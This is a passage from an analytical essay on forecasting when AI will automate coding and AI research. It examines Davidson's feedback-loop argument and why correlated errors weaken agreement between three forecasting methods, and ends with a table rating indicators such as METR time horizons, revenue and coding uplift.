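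The first row also shows why February 2027 is a poor headline date. The filtered model assumes that the acceleration is real and that the August model was right, but that one of its unlikely outcomes occurred. In the example, that combination has only a 10% or 17% chance. If the acceleration is real, the forecaster should mostly conclude that the August model needs fixing, and a repaired model might give a different date for a SAR. Lifland and his colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions, and they didn't adopt the February date as their own forecast.

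Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If AI caused the acceleration in progress, better models provide more labour than he had thought; otherwise, research effort must be producing better models more easily. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up therefore has to raise their estimate of at least one step, and can't simply return to the August forecast even if they doubt that AI was the cause.

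Davidson also argues that if extra labour doubled the speed of research, this rules out the view that a shortage of chips would already have held research back. His argument assumes that labour caused the doubling. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, the doubling is weak evidence of what labour could have done alone. Davidson thinks a shortage of chips could still slow research later, so he has revised his timelines much more than his view on whether an intelligence explosion follows.

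### Do three methods count as three pieces of evidence?

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave nearly the same date for an AC. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, and he took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident than the mixture implied.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent, because one estimate may be too high and another too low, so averaging them cancels some of the error. Methods that share a source of error can agree on the wrong answer. Kokotajlo's methods share several sources of error.

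He chose the inputs for all three methods, so his general sense of how close automated coding is could affect every one. In the August forecasts, the three methods gave nearly the same date, while his median and Lifland's were 26 months apart, which suggests that this influence matters. If the date depends less on the method than on the forecaster, agreement between methods mostly shows that the forecaster is consistent.

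The methods also share a simulation. Each method helps set the level of capability that an AC requires, and the simulation then calculates when a company will reach that level. If the simulation has effective compute growing too fast, all three dates will be too early. The methods also share some data. The data on revenue growth and the uplift surveys come mainly from Anthropic, and its Opus 4.6 affected both the growth rate and the threshold for time horizons.

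All three methods also focus largely on coding. This is true even of the revenue method, because coding tools are a large source of Anthropic's sales. If AI becomes excellent at coding but still can't work out what a company wants built, all three will predict an AC too early.

Correlation between the errors reduces the benefit of averaging. For *n* estimates that are equally uncertain, with a correlation of *ρ* between the errors of each pair, the formula is:

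standard error of the average = standard error of one × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error is the typical size of an error. Suppose it is 12 months for each of three methods. If their errors are independent, averaging the methods cuts it by 42%, to 6.9 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it by 18%, to 9.8 months. With a correlation of 0.8, the cut is only 7%, to 11.2 months, and even averaging a hundred such methods would cut it by only about 10%.

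Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is surely below 1. METR's tests could go wrong without affecting what customers pay, and a price war could cut revenue without affecting time horizons. If the three dates had been ten years apart, Kokotajlo would have known that at least one was badly wrong. Their agreement makes that kind of error less likely, but all three could still share an error.

Kokotajlo also compared the results with the grading of *AI 2027*, which again gave a similar date and led him to move his median one month earlier. But the grading also uses time horizons, revenue and uplift, so including it counts some of the evidence twice. The November methods overlap even more, because most of them depend on METR's assessment or on what Anthropic and its staff report.

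Counting forecasters can also overstate the evidence. If ten people bring their dates forward after reading METR's assessment, they are giving ten opinions about one new piece of evidence. Kokotajlo partly based his doubling time for uplift on the views of Lifland and Greenblatt, so even forecasters who publish separate dates aren't fully independent.

Combining indicators helps most when they have different weaknesses. The ratings below are for forecasting an AC or a SAR:

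| Indicator | Current value | Growth rate | Threshold | Open to gaming? | Who controls the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Good up to about 16 hours on METR's older tasks, poor above that | Fair: doubles every three to five months | Poor: estimates run from one month to 100 years or infinity | Somewhat, through training on similar tasks or cheating | METR |
| ECI | Good for public models | Good, though the reason for the 2024 speed-up is unclear | None agreed | Somewhat, through tuning for benchmarks | Epoch AI; Anthropic for its own version |
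| Revenue | Good if the accounting is consistent | Fair: has varied a lot within a year | Poor: Larsen's range for AGI is $100 billion to $10 trillion | Hard to fake, but prices and accounting affect it | The companies |
| Share of code written by AI | Fair: definitions differ | Poor near 100% | Poor: even 100% might not mean an AC | Very | The companies |
| Code per engineer | Fair: doesn't measure value | Fair | None agreed | Very | The companies |
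| Coding uplift | Poor: estimates run from 1.04x to 4x | Poor: doubling times run from two to seven months | Fair: roughly 10x to 100x | Surveys are, randomized trials much less so | METR for trials; mostly Anthropic for surveys |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | Fair: about 2x, but 1.3x or 3x is possible | Poor: only a year of data | None agreed for an AC or a SAR | Somewhat, since it relies on benchmarks | Anthropic, which gave METR access |
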